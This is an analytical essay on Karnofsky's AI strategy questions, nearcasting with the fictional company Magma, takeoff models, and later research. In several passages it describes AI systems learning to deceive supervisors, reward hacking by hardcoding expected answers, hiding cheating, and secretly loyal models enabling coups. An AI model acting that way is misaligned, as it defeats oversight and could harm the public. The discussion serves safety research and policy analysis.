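Karnofsky put this question first because the choice between caution and competition depends so heavily on it. If there were good arguments that alignment is very hard and needs "heroic coordination", he thought funders could spend huge sums on persuasion alone and push developers and governments to cooperate. They could instead spend huge sums on speeding up the countries and companies most likely to use AI wisely if there were good arguments that alignment isn't very hard. He also considered a third answer, that alignment is hopeless for systems built with deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that is used to build today's AI. Funders might then explore other ways of building AI and argue against further investment in deep learning.

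The example of the donor and the careful company showed that "hard" and "easy" are too crude for these decisions. Karnofsky offers more precise versions of the question. One is how long developers would have to delay transformative AI to bring the chance of a world run by misaligned AI below some level. Amodei and Lifland still disagreed about that in 2026.

Karnofsky would start by reading up on alignment and then write what he called an "anytime alignment" plan. The writer imagines suddenly learning that someone could build transformative AI within a few months using today's techniques, and sets out exactly how they would respond. They might train an AI for one helpful task, such as safety research or advising people on strategy, starting with small contained experiments and changing the method until the system behaved as they wanted. Then they would train it more broadly while limiting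 what it could do. Finally, the writer estimates the probability of catastrophe under this plan, shows it to people who disagree, and tries to answer their objections.

Any such probability would be mostly guesswork, but the exercise should still help. Two people who give very different numbers for the same plan can look for the step they disagree about, which is hard to do when they argue about alignment in general.

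Another approach was to write down many narrower claims, argue for each, and drop the ones that did not hold up. One of Karnofsky's example claims is that catastrophe remains very likely if developers rely on human feedback plus the best results of five existing safety programmes. He was less hopeful about surveys and debates, except as a supplement.

Karnofsky knew of fewer than ten people trying to write something that would substantially change readers' minds about how difficult alignment is. He expected the difficulty to become clearer as AI improved, but thought it could stay ambiguous for a long time, and that funders would want to start some of the work well before it was clear.

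### The AI deployment problem

Karnofsky and Muehlhauser used the term "AI deployment problem" for the question of how and when to build and use powerful AI while unsure how safe it is and how close rivals are. In Karnofsky's example, a company is at least 95% confident that it could scale up one of its systems into a "virtual scientist" in three months, at a price it can afford. This system could automate research and quickly produce extremely advanced technology. But the company would need at least another year to be confident of aligning it, and has little idea whether its competitors are close to building one too.

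The company could build the system anyway and hope for the best, propose to other companies that they all move carefully, or go to its government. Karnofsky asks what the company should show its rivals, whom in government it should approach, and what it should ask for. These details matter because a competitor shown proof that a virtual scientist is three months away might cooperate, but it might also hurry.

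His method was to write out many scenarios like this, choose the best moves in each, and look for moves that keep coming up. He had tried some of this and ended up with a simple flowchart. Protecting a trained model from thieves seemed to him extremely important in a wide range of cases, and extremely difficult. Security matters because a careful company that spends a year on alignment gains little if someone steals the model in the meantime and runs it at once. Other possible preparations were rules for deciding when research is too dangerous to publish, and ways for companies and governments to coordinate. He saw limited value in coordination for its own sake and wanted each arrangement to have a specific purpose.

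Karnofsky counted "zero plausible-seeming proposals" for what a company in this position should generally do, and at most a handful of people trying to produce one within a year. He admitted that playing with wacky hypothetical scenarios didn't have a great reputation. The scenario is much less wacky now that AI has begun to work at the frontier of science, and this question probably had the nearest deadline of any on the list. An answer is useful only if companies have it before they decide, whereas an estimate of how hard alignment is can still help if it comes late.

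### What if alignment succeeds?

In his question about a realistic best case, Karnofsky supposed that alignment turned out to be straightforward and cheap, and that the people at every leading AI company wanted what is best for the world. Even with such extraordinary luck, he found it daunting to describe how the world would get to a great outcome. Someone would have to decide who may create digital people and how voting should work once anyone can copy a voter. Countries might also need some form of global governance to stop them racing to settle the galaxy.

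Karnofsky hoped for a plan that its supporters could announce without frightening everybody else. Secretly intending to set up a world government by force, while trusting nobody else to do the same, would not meet that standard. He also did not want to rely on asking the AI what to do, partly because developers might keep early systems narrow for safety, and narrow systems might be unable to answer such questions.

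A reader called Mauricio replied to Karnofsky that the list left out the question of how good the future will be if transformative AI is aligned. Some people expect it to be amazing, because most people would have good values after enough reflection and AI could help them reflect and cooperate. They should concentrate on alignment. Others expect that AI will serve people with bad or mediocre values, or that competition will wear away much of what is valuable. They have reason to put a large share of their effort into better institutions and cooperation. Mauricio later wondered whether his question lumped several together.

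The list already covers some of this. Its question about medium-run outcomes includes how one country's lead would change the odds of various futures, and Open Philanthropy researchers had built a rough spreadsheet to estimate that. Karnofsky said people would rightly mock the spreadsheet if anyone relied on it for a big decision. Still, Mauricio's question deserved its own place on the list. The previous year, Karnofsky had placed Adversarial Technological Maturity second from the bottom in his ranking of outcomes, and it can happen even when every AI does exactly what its owner wants. How much solving alignment would achieve therefore depends heavily on how likely that outcome is.

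### Who could do the work?

Karnofsky thought the vast majority of people were unsuited to these questions, but he worried that some of the few who were suited would rule themselves out for lack of experience or mathematical brilliance. He proposed that they find out in stages:

1. Read a question and picture a free day to work on it. Anyone who has no idea what they would do can stop there.
2. Learn enough background to begin thinking and writing, without trying to read everything. Someone who hates this, or keeps reading without getting any closer to starting, can stop.
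3. Set aside a day and see whether it produces at least two hours of focused work. If it doesn't, try a couple more times before giving up.
4. Find four weeks and put in at least 60 focused hours, which is three hours a day for five days a week. The hours can be uneven.
5. Spend several months on the question, aiming for a rough draft that argues for one useful point and could go on the Effective Altruism Forum. Then see what other people think of it.

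Karnofsky expected most people to drop out during the first three stages, which don't require leaving a job. That is the best feature of the test, since people who misjudge their own ability can find out before they quit.

The test is better at finding people who can keep going than people who are right. In *The Wicked Problem Experience*, Karnofsky describes problems like these as so vaguely defined that it isn't clear how he would know whether he had solved them. Someone could therefore do 60 hours of absorbing work and feel they were making progress without making any. Outside criticism comes only at the end, so it would make sense to ask for some during the first four weeks.

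Besides stamina, Karnofsky wanted people who were original enough to develop a whole worldview of their own but would choose to work on someone else's priorities. His example was Nate Soares, who gave up a ten-year quest to reform how governments work and began supporting, and then working for, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation.

Karnofsky claimed that a highly talented generalist with no background in AI could become one of the 25 most broadly knowledgeable people on alignment within a year. In the appendix he thought it would probably take less than six months of full-time work for someone with strong general technical ability. He meant breadth rather than depth, with the person understanding at least 90% of the important parts of what they had read and having defensible opinions on at least 80% of the main research programmes. The ranking was as of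 early 2022, and he hoped the standard would rise. The claim is less surprising because the field was small. By his count, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had probably each published fewer than ten papers focused on safety.

A reader called matthewp thought a year was far too short, because useful alignment research requires understanding how researchers make AI more capable. He thought newcomers without that understanding would propose ideas that weren't technically grounded. He suggested working backwards from a disaster, asking what form the dangerous AI took, which existing systems it developed from and how people could have prevented the disaster. His objection about technical understanding is only partly fair, since Karnofsky told newcomers to study deep learning and train some small systems themselves. But Karnofsky admitted that he hadn't found time to train any himself. Someone who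 has never trained a model can probably compare research programmes, but an anytime alignment plan from that person would be hard to trust.

Mauricio raised a similar doubt about governance. Muehlhauser had advised people to study widely, talk to veterans and work in a government or a leading AI company, ideally both, before attempting research on strategy. Otherwise, they should take a narrow question from someone with that experience. Karnofsky, by contrast, seemed to be telling them just to start. Karnofsky agreed that experience would help a lot with the actual work, though not with testing one's fit. But he thought its benefits diminished, that several years inside an institution weren't necessary, and that conversations with insiders might be enough. That seems right for modelling takeoff, but less convincing for the deployment problem, where the answer depends on what a company's leaders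 and a government's officials could do in a few weeks.

### New causes

Effective altruists sometimes talk about finding "Cause X", a problem more important than any they now work on. They also look for "crucial considerations", ideas that would overturn their existing priorities. Karnofsky thought both searches were valuable, but he considered at least some of his questions more valuable. He observed that the movement's main causes all dated from its very early days or before. Nick Bostrom's paper on the enormous value of the long-run future appeared in 2003, eight years before effective altruism had a name. In more than a decade nobody had found a new cause that looked competitive, although the people who identified the original ones were still around.

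That is some evidence that the easy discoveries are gone, but a decade is a short time in the history of moral ideas. A movement that has built organisations and careers around certain causes may also be slow to recognise a better one. Karnofsky was more forgiving in the ship essay, where he excused steering's poor record on the grounds that the important events had been too hard to see.

His other argument is stronger. Even if the most important problem turns out to be something bizarre, like the suffering of electrons, getting through the arrival of transformative AI safely would still be a good way to tackle it, because a wiser and more powerful civilization could take it over. He compares this to a person in mortal danger, who should escape first and think about life goals afterwards.

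This argument works for problems that can wait, but not for discoveries that would change what a good transition looks like, such as a reason to think that a future that people are about to make permanent is worse than it seems. Karnofsky himself argues that this century may lock in the future for billions of years, so such a discovery would be far more useful before the transition than after it. His argument supports putting less into the search for new causes in general, but gives no reason to neglect looking for discoveries of this kind. He partly allowed for this by suggesting that work on his list, especially on how to value long-run outcomes, might also turn up crucial considerations.

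### Big questions or small pieces?

Other researchers preferred to write about a single historical case, the meaning of a term or one narrow subquestion, for others to build on. Karnofsky called this completely reasonable, especially as practice, but favoured going straight for the question one most wants to answer. People who do that learn to skip details that won't change the conclusion. A rough overall answer also shows where narrower work would be useful. For example, the biological anchors report on AI timelines handled many of its subquestions briefly or badly, and those later became subjects of other reports and debates.

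Muehlhauser (2022) went further that April in *Tips for conducting worldview investigations*. He had come to think that single papers of under 100 pages usually add little strategic understanding, and said he learned more from work that takes one to five years of full-time effort. One of his examples was Saif Khan's series on the computer chip supply chain, in which Muehlhauser saw real progress only at about the eighth paper, two years in.

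A commenter argued that this example supports the opposite approach. Khan published short papers, others could criticise them, and the larger picture emerged from those papers, which is how research normally works. Muehlhauser accepted that progress can be incremental, but said this almost never works when different authors build on each other's short papers. A single author or team carries over context and unwritten knowledge from one paper to the next.

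Open Philanthropy's own work on AI timelines fits Clarke's reply better than Karnofsky's advice. It ran to about 1,185 pages, mainly in five reports, one of which dealt only with how much computing the human brain does. Clarke gives that question as an example of strategy research, since the answer helps to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. He says strategy research can be narrow, and he recommends narrow questions especially to junior researchers because such questions tend to be easier to make progress on. That is probably better advice than Karnofsky's for a newcomer working alone, with four free weeks and no team to provide the larger picture.

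## What researchers did with the questions

Karnofsky wrote the longest response to his own list of questions. In August 2022, six months after publishing it, he began a series of posts on the AI deployment problem and the difficulty of alignment. A few other people tried to answer individual questions. Much more research has since appeared on the same subjects, with no clear sign that his essays influenced it.

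### Nearcasting

The questions were hard partly because they were about a technology that might be decades away, in a world nobody could describe. Karnofsky got around this by "nearcasting", which means answering strategic questions as if transformative AI arrived in a world much like today's. He took the name from "nowcasting", which means projecting who would win an election if people voted today.

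Karnofsky thought a nearcast would give people a starting point, which they could revise by asking how the real future will differ and whether that changes what they should do. He also thought it was especially valuable to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, because there would be little time to think if it did. If people repeated the exercise every so often, they could see how the resulting advice changed. He admitted that this wasn't a good feedback loop, but the field had few others.

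Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Framing AI strategy*, lists nearcasting among ten ways to approach AI strategy. He writes that one reason to concentrate on AI arriving early is that if it comes later, more people will have worked on it by then, and today's researchers will have had time to change their plans.

Karnofsky's series follows an imaginary company called Magma, which he borrowed from a scenario by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. Magma's leaders have good reason to think they could build something like PASTA within a year. They would train it with human feedback on a wide range of tasks and would know little about how it worked internally. Magma is far enough ahead, or its rivals are careful enough, that it can spend an extra 6 to 24 months on safety before anyone else deploys something comparable.

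Magma has to weigh action risk, the chance that its own AI causes a catastrophe, against inaction risk, the chance that someone else's AI causes one while Magma holds back. Suppose that deploying now carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that another year of safety work would cut this to 3%. Magma should wait if rivals have less than about a 7% chance of causing a catastrophe during that year, and deploy if their chance is higher. For example, the total risk of waiting is about 8% if the rivals' chance is 5%, and about 13% if it is 10%.

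These figures are invented, and they ignore any risk from rivals after Magma deploys. But they show how the decision could depend on a few percentage points in a number Magma can only guess. Karnofsky warns that a company in this position could easily persuade itself that its systems were safer than everyone else's.

He proposes that Magma build AI that is safe enough to reduce the danger from other people's AI. Such systems could patch security holes before dangerous systems exploited them, do alignment research, or help governments detect reckless projects. They would need to be honest, explain their reasoning clearly and let people correct them or shut them down.

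Training for honesty is difficult because supervisors can only reward answers that look honest to them, so an AI might learn to deceive them in ways they can't detect. Karnofsky suggested extra-large penalties for the deception that is hardest to catch, along with tests that imitate situations where an AI could seize power. He concluded that misaligned AI was a serious risk but not inevitable.

Two researchers who extended the scenario doubted that a small chance of catching deception would discourage it much. Supervisors would also have to know which kinds of deception are hard to catch, and avoid punishing honest behaviour by mistake. One researcher gave Magma a 25% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and expected that doubling the effort to reduce the risk would lower it by only about 3% in relative terms. The other gave Magma a 56% chance and expected a reduction of only about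 0.4%.

This is close to the "anytime alignment" exercise that Karnofsky had recommended in February. As he had hoped, the two could identify particular steps where they disagreed with him. But although they assumed the same company, methods and deadline, one thought success more than twice as likely as the other did. Fixing the scenario removes some of the uncertainty about alignment, but apparently not most of it.

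### A plan for Magma

Karnofsky's *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022) introduces a second imaginary organisation, IAIA, which tracks AI projects and tries to stop dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to an agency backed by a treaty. Its main strength is that governments usually take its advice. The plan has three phases.

1. Before anyone has transformative AI that is safe to use, Magma works on alignment, protects its models from thieves and makes deals with competitors. These could include mergers, or shares in each other's companies. IAIA monitors projects and helps cautious companies share information that would be dangerous to publish.
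2. Once Magma has powerful systems that it trusts, it deploys them to protect the world from less careful developers. It also uses them to build better systems, so that cautious companies stay ahead.
3. When misaligned AI is no longer a major worry, people and governments might still use advanced technology to seize power and make their rule permanent.

If gentler measures fail in either of the first two phases, IAIA might urge governments to suppress dangerous projects, with cyberattacks or threats of military force if necessary. Karnofsky even considers, as a true last resort, deploying a system that has a real chance of causing a catastrophe, if others are about to deploy something worse.

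In February Karnofsky had found no plausible proposal for what a company close to transformative AI should generally do, so even a rough one was progress. But a company couldn't yet follow it as advice. He doesn't say how Magma should divide its effort among these activities, because he thinks that depends too much on the details. He also assumes that Magma and IAIA are both competent and well-meaning, and that each sees the other that way. This makes it easier to list what they could do together, but a real company would have to decide what to do when it doesn't trust the regulator, or when no regulator has much influence.

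In December 2022 Karnofsky wrote a shorter version for general readers, which compared the situation to a race through a minefield where a single mine could endanger all the racers. Cautious developers have to move slowly enough to avoid the mines but fast enough to contain the incautious developers. He thought this would be nerve-wracking even if making an AI system safe took only 10% more effort, because so many developers might not bother.

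Karnofsky didn't expect ordinary commercial incentives to be enough. A company can profit from an AI system that behaves well in normal use, even if it would behave differently given a chance to take power. A company also needs some protection against hackers, but perhaps not enough to stop a hostile state. And shareholders could sue a company that gave up profits to avoid a global catastrophe, so he wanted AI companies to set up governance that could make such decisions. He also noted that deals to avoid a race would need careful design to comply with antitrust law, which was a good warning, given the lawsuit over the proposed slowdown in 2026.

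### Was nearcasting a good method?

One reader called the use of the word "nearcasting" "pretty fake". Nowcasting has earned some trust because election and weather forecasters can check their results and improve, but nobody can do this with predictions about Magma. The reader suggested the name "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA, instead. Another reader found the approach interesting but thought such a complicated subject might need more rigorous theoretical work, with researchers stating their assumptions and tracking each argument and rebuttal.

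Karnofsky had raised a similar doubt when he introduced the method. He expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects later, and thought its conclusions would deserve far less trust than those of good natural science. He defended the method anyway, arguing that a method's track record is usually inconclusive and that many valuable innovations came from people who tried to be reasonable about a neglected question. His argument gives a reason to try nearcasting, but it doesn't help anyone notice when a nearcast has gone wrong.

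His comparison with the weather is more useful. Someone can predict that the world will warm over several decades without knowing whether it will rain on a given day next month. Similarly, a good nearcast should find themes that hold in many possible futures. The series has done fairly well by that standard, because model theft, pressure to race and the difficulty of making deals between companies remain serious problems in 2026.

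The scenario's details have held up less well. Karnofsky gave Magma a comfortable lead to simplify the scenario, but this removes much of the problem that AI companies now say they face. He also admitted that his setup implied a faster takeoff than he expected. He thought developers might instead be deciding, for the 20th time in a year, whether to release a slightly more capable and slightly more dangerous system. That describes 2026 better, and it makes the deployment problem harder in one way, because no single release is obviously the one to stop.

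The series had some influence on technical research. The speaker in *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it* says he is "cribbing heavily" from Karnofsky's deployment analysis, though they disagree on some points. He uses the nearcast to judge which kinds of alignment research he likes, which is stronger evidence of influence than a citation. Karnofsky had complained in his list of questions that hardly anyone was comparing research directions in this way.

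### Other direct responses

One reader of the list took up its question about which well-defined research would help with the hardest parts of alignment. He examined only interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. His first two posts appeared in May 2022, and the main one analysed seven scenarios in which interpretability might help solve alignment. He said his answer would be incomplete because he didn't plan to look closely at other kinds of research, and he hoped someone else would use his work in a broader comparison.

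*What success looks like*, by Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues, followed in June and links to the list. Stein-Perlman cites it as an example of working from "theories of victory", which means imagining futures that go well, working out why they did, and looking for ways to bring those conditions about. This approach is close to Karnofsky's question about a realistic best case. It also corrects for a weakness of nearcasting, which can produce sensible moves for Magma without showing that they would together lead to a good future.

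*Speedrun: AI Alignment Prizes*, from February 2023, also links to the list, which includes the question of what result would deserve a $1 billion prize. The link shows that the author knew of the question, though other people were also discussing alignment prizes.

In February 2022, almost immediately after the list came out, 80,000 Hours added a note about it to *Research questions that could have a big social impact, organised by discipline*. The note called the new questions particularly high-impact and encouraged suitable readers to explore them. But 80,000 Hours didn't merge them into its own lists, partly because they were unlike the work done in most academic departments.

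### Takeoff speeds at Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy had already begun some of the most substantial work on the questions before the list appeared. Tom Davidson, a researcher there, built a model of takeoff speeds and published his report in 2023. The model tracks "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train an AI with improvements in the software. In the model, as AI automates more tasks, it speeds up research on both chips and software, which makes the next tasks easier to automate.

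Suppose AI that can do all of people's cognitive work needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do a fifth of it. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, closing the gap takes four years. If help from AI raises the growth to thirtyfold, it takes less than three. Davidson's median estimate for this transition was about three years. That is much longer than the few weeks in Karnofsky's most extreme case, but it would still give governments very little time.

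Davidson's later work looks more closely at software, because better software can run on existing chips, without new factories. It examines whether AI systems that improve their own software could keep accelerating even with a fixed supply of chips. The answer depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In a simple model, research effort grows in proportion to the quality of the software. If doubling cumulative research produces 1.5 doublings in software quality, each doubling in quality takes about 21% less time than the one before. If it produces only 0.75 doublings, each takes about 26% longer.

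The question is therefore now narrower than "fast or slow?" and easier to test. Amodei's report that AI began to speed up its own development in the summer of 2026 suggests the loop has started. It doesn't show which side of the line the loop is on, because AI could speed up research for a while even if each improvement were harder than the last.

### Later work on alignment and coups

Research on the difficulty of alignment has advanced without apparent help from the list. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested when alignment training carries over to very different situations. Training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about how Claude should act, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like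 those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

The last result matters most for Karnofsky's question. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought that both approaches worked. Karnofsky suggested an experiment to catch the same kind of mistake, in which careful raters check a model trained to please hurried ones. The findings suggest that developers can make alignment training carry over better by teaching reasons as well as correct behaviour, but they don't show that this will work on much more capable models. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so the question remains open even for people with access to the best models.

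Research on AI-enabled coups addressed another danger, which Karnofsky's appendix had named. In 2025 Davidson and two colleagues argued that AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Coups have usually required the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems could replace many of them. A leader might openly order the systems to be loyal to him, or someone at an AI company might train them to be secretly loyal. A small group might keep the most powerful AI for itself and use it to plan the coup or develop weapons.

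Davidson had worked for Karnofsky's organisation, so the list could have influenced his work through conversations, even though the work shows no clear sign of it. Davidson may also have influenced Karnofsky. The list treated theft of AI models as a leading security problem, but in 2025 Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that it may be even more important to stop AI systems or people from tampering with the research that produces future models. A company that prevented all theft could still train a model that secretly served one of its own staff.

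### How many people took up the questions?

Caleb Parikh, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, commented on Karnofsky's list, asking to hear from anyone who had started working on the questions because of it. He had met few people who had put in substantial effort, but many who supported others trying. He was considering grants to encourage more people to work on the questions.

The Effective Altruism Forum records about 40 posts and comments that link to the list, including several duplicates. Many are newsletters, collections of research ideas or career advice. Only a few have titles suggesting that they answer one of the questions. One of these, a post on how to value long-run outcomes, appeared three days after the list and received 4 points from voters.

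Neither piece of evidence is conclusive. Parikh could only speak about people he had met, and researchers may use a list without linking to it. Karnofsky also expected most people who tried the questions to give up early, so a handful of serious attempts might be a reasonable result. But he had hoped to show that outsiders could do this work, and the most substantial answers came from him and from colleagues who were already paid to work on such questions. He had said Open Philanthropy might offer funding or prizes to people who wanted to try. Without a grant, someone who had spent a free day on a question would probably have had to stop before spending four weeks on it.

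### Concrete projects and questions that can wait

By 2025 Karnofsky was recommending a different kind of work, with a clear goal, a boss and measurable results. He told 80,000 Hours that there were now plenty of such projects in AI safety. He used to find the field frustrating because people could rarely tell whether they had achieved anything, and even at Open Philanthropy, whether someone had done a good job was mostly a matter of opinion. He had also become very positive about alignment research, which he used to expect little from.

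One of his examples concerns "reward hacking", where a model scores well on a task without actually doing it. A programming model might write the expected answers into an app instead of making the app work. Researchers can tell the model during training that such tricks are acceptable, then tell it in normal use that they aren't. They hope the model won't learn to break rules, because it wasn't breaking any when it received the reward. Karnofsky said this apparently works to some extent.

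One goal of the list was research that newcomers can join, and this is progress towards it. Another was research that would help with the hardest parts of alignment, but a project can be easy to measure without helping with those. Karnofsky acknowledged that a model might seem to cheat less because it had become better at hiding its cheating. He thought researchers could put some limits on this possibility because today's models were still unreliable at hiding things, an argument that gets weaker as models improve.

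A group of AI strategy researchers has since argued that strategy still needs attention, but that people should choose questions by when they will need the answers. At some point AI could give the world 100 times its current capacity for strategic research. The researchers guess this might happen in about five years, though it could take anywhere from 1.5 to 15. They argue that questions that can wait until then usually should, even if they are more important than the ones that can't.

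On this view, researchers should study AI's early effects, near-term concentrations of power and decisions that will be hard to reverse. They should mostly postpone detailed work on dividing up galaxies or designing laws for superintelligent AI. The paper also rejects the idea that people already know what to do in the near term and only need to do it. This is a useful check on Karnofsky's enthusiasm for concrete projects, because a long list of projects doesn't show which matter most.

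A reader replied that the argument justifies discounting questions but not excluding them altogether. If there is a 50% chance that AI will later do more than 100 times as much work on a question, research on it today loses about half its expected value, and if the chance is 90%, it loses about 90%. Some questions would still be worth studying after a discount of half, because the best project in one area can easily be more than twice as valuable as the best in another. The reader also doubted that anyone could often be more than 90% sure of getting this help in time. AI might become good at engineering long before philosophy, or the company with the best systems might not use them for strategy.

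Applied to Karnofsky's list, the argument would move most of the work on comparing utopias and governing digital people near the bottom. It would keep the deployment problem near the top, because companies have to decide how to build and use powerful AI before they can rely on its advice. The difficulty of alignment belongs near the top too, at least for the systems that will provide the advice, because postponing the other questions is only safe if those systems answer honestly.
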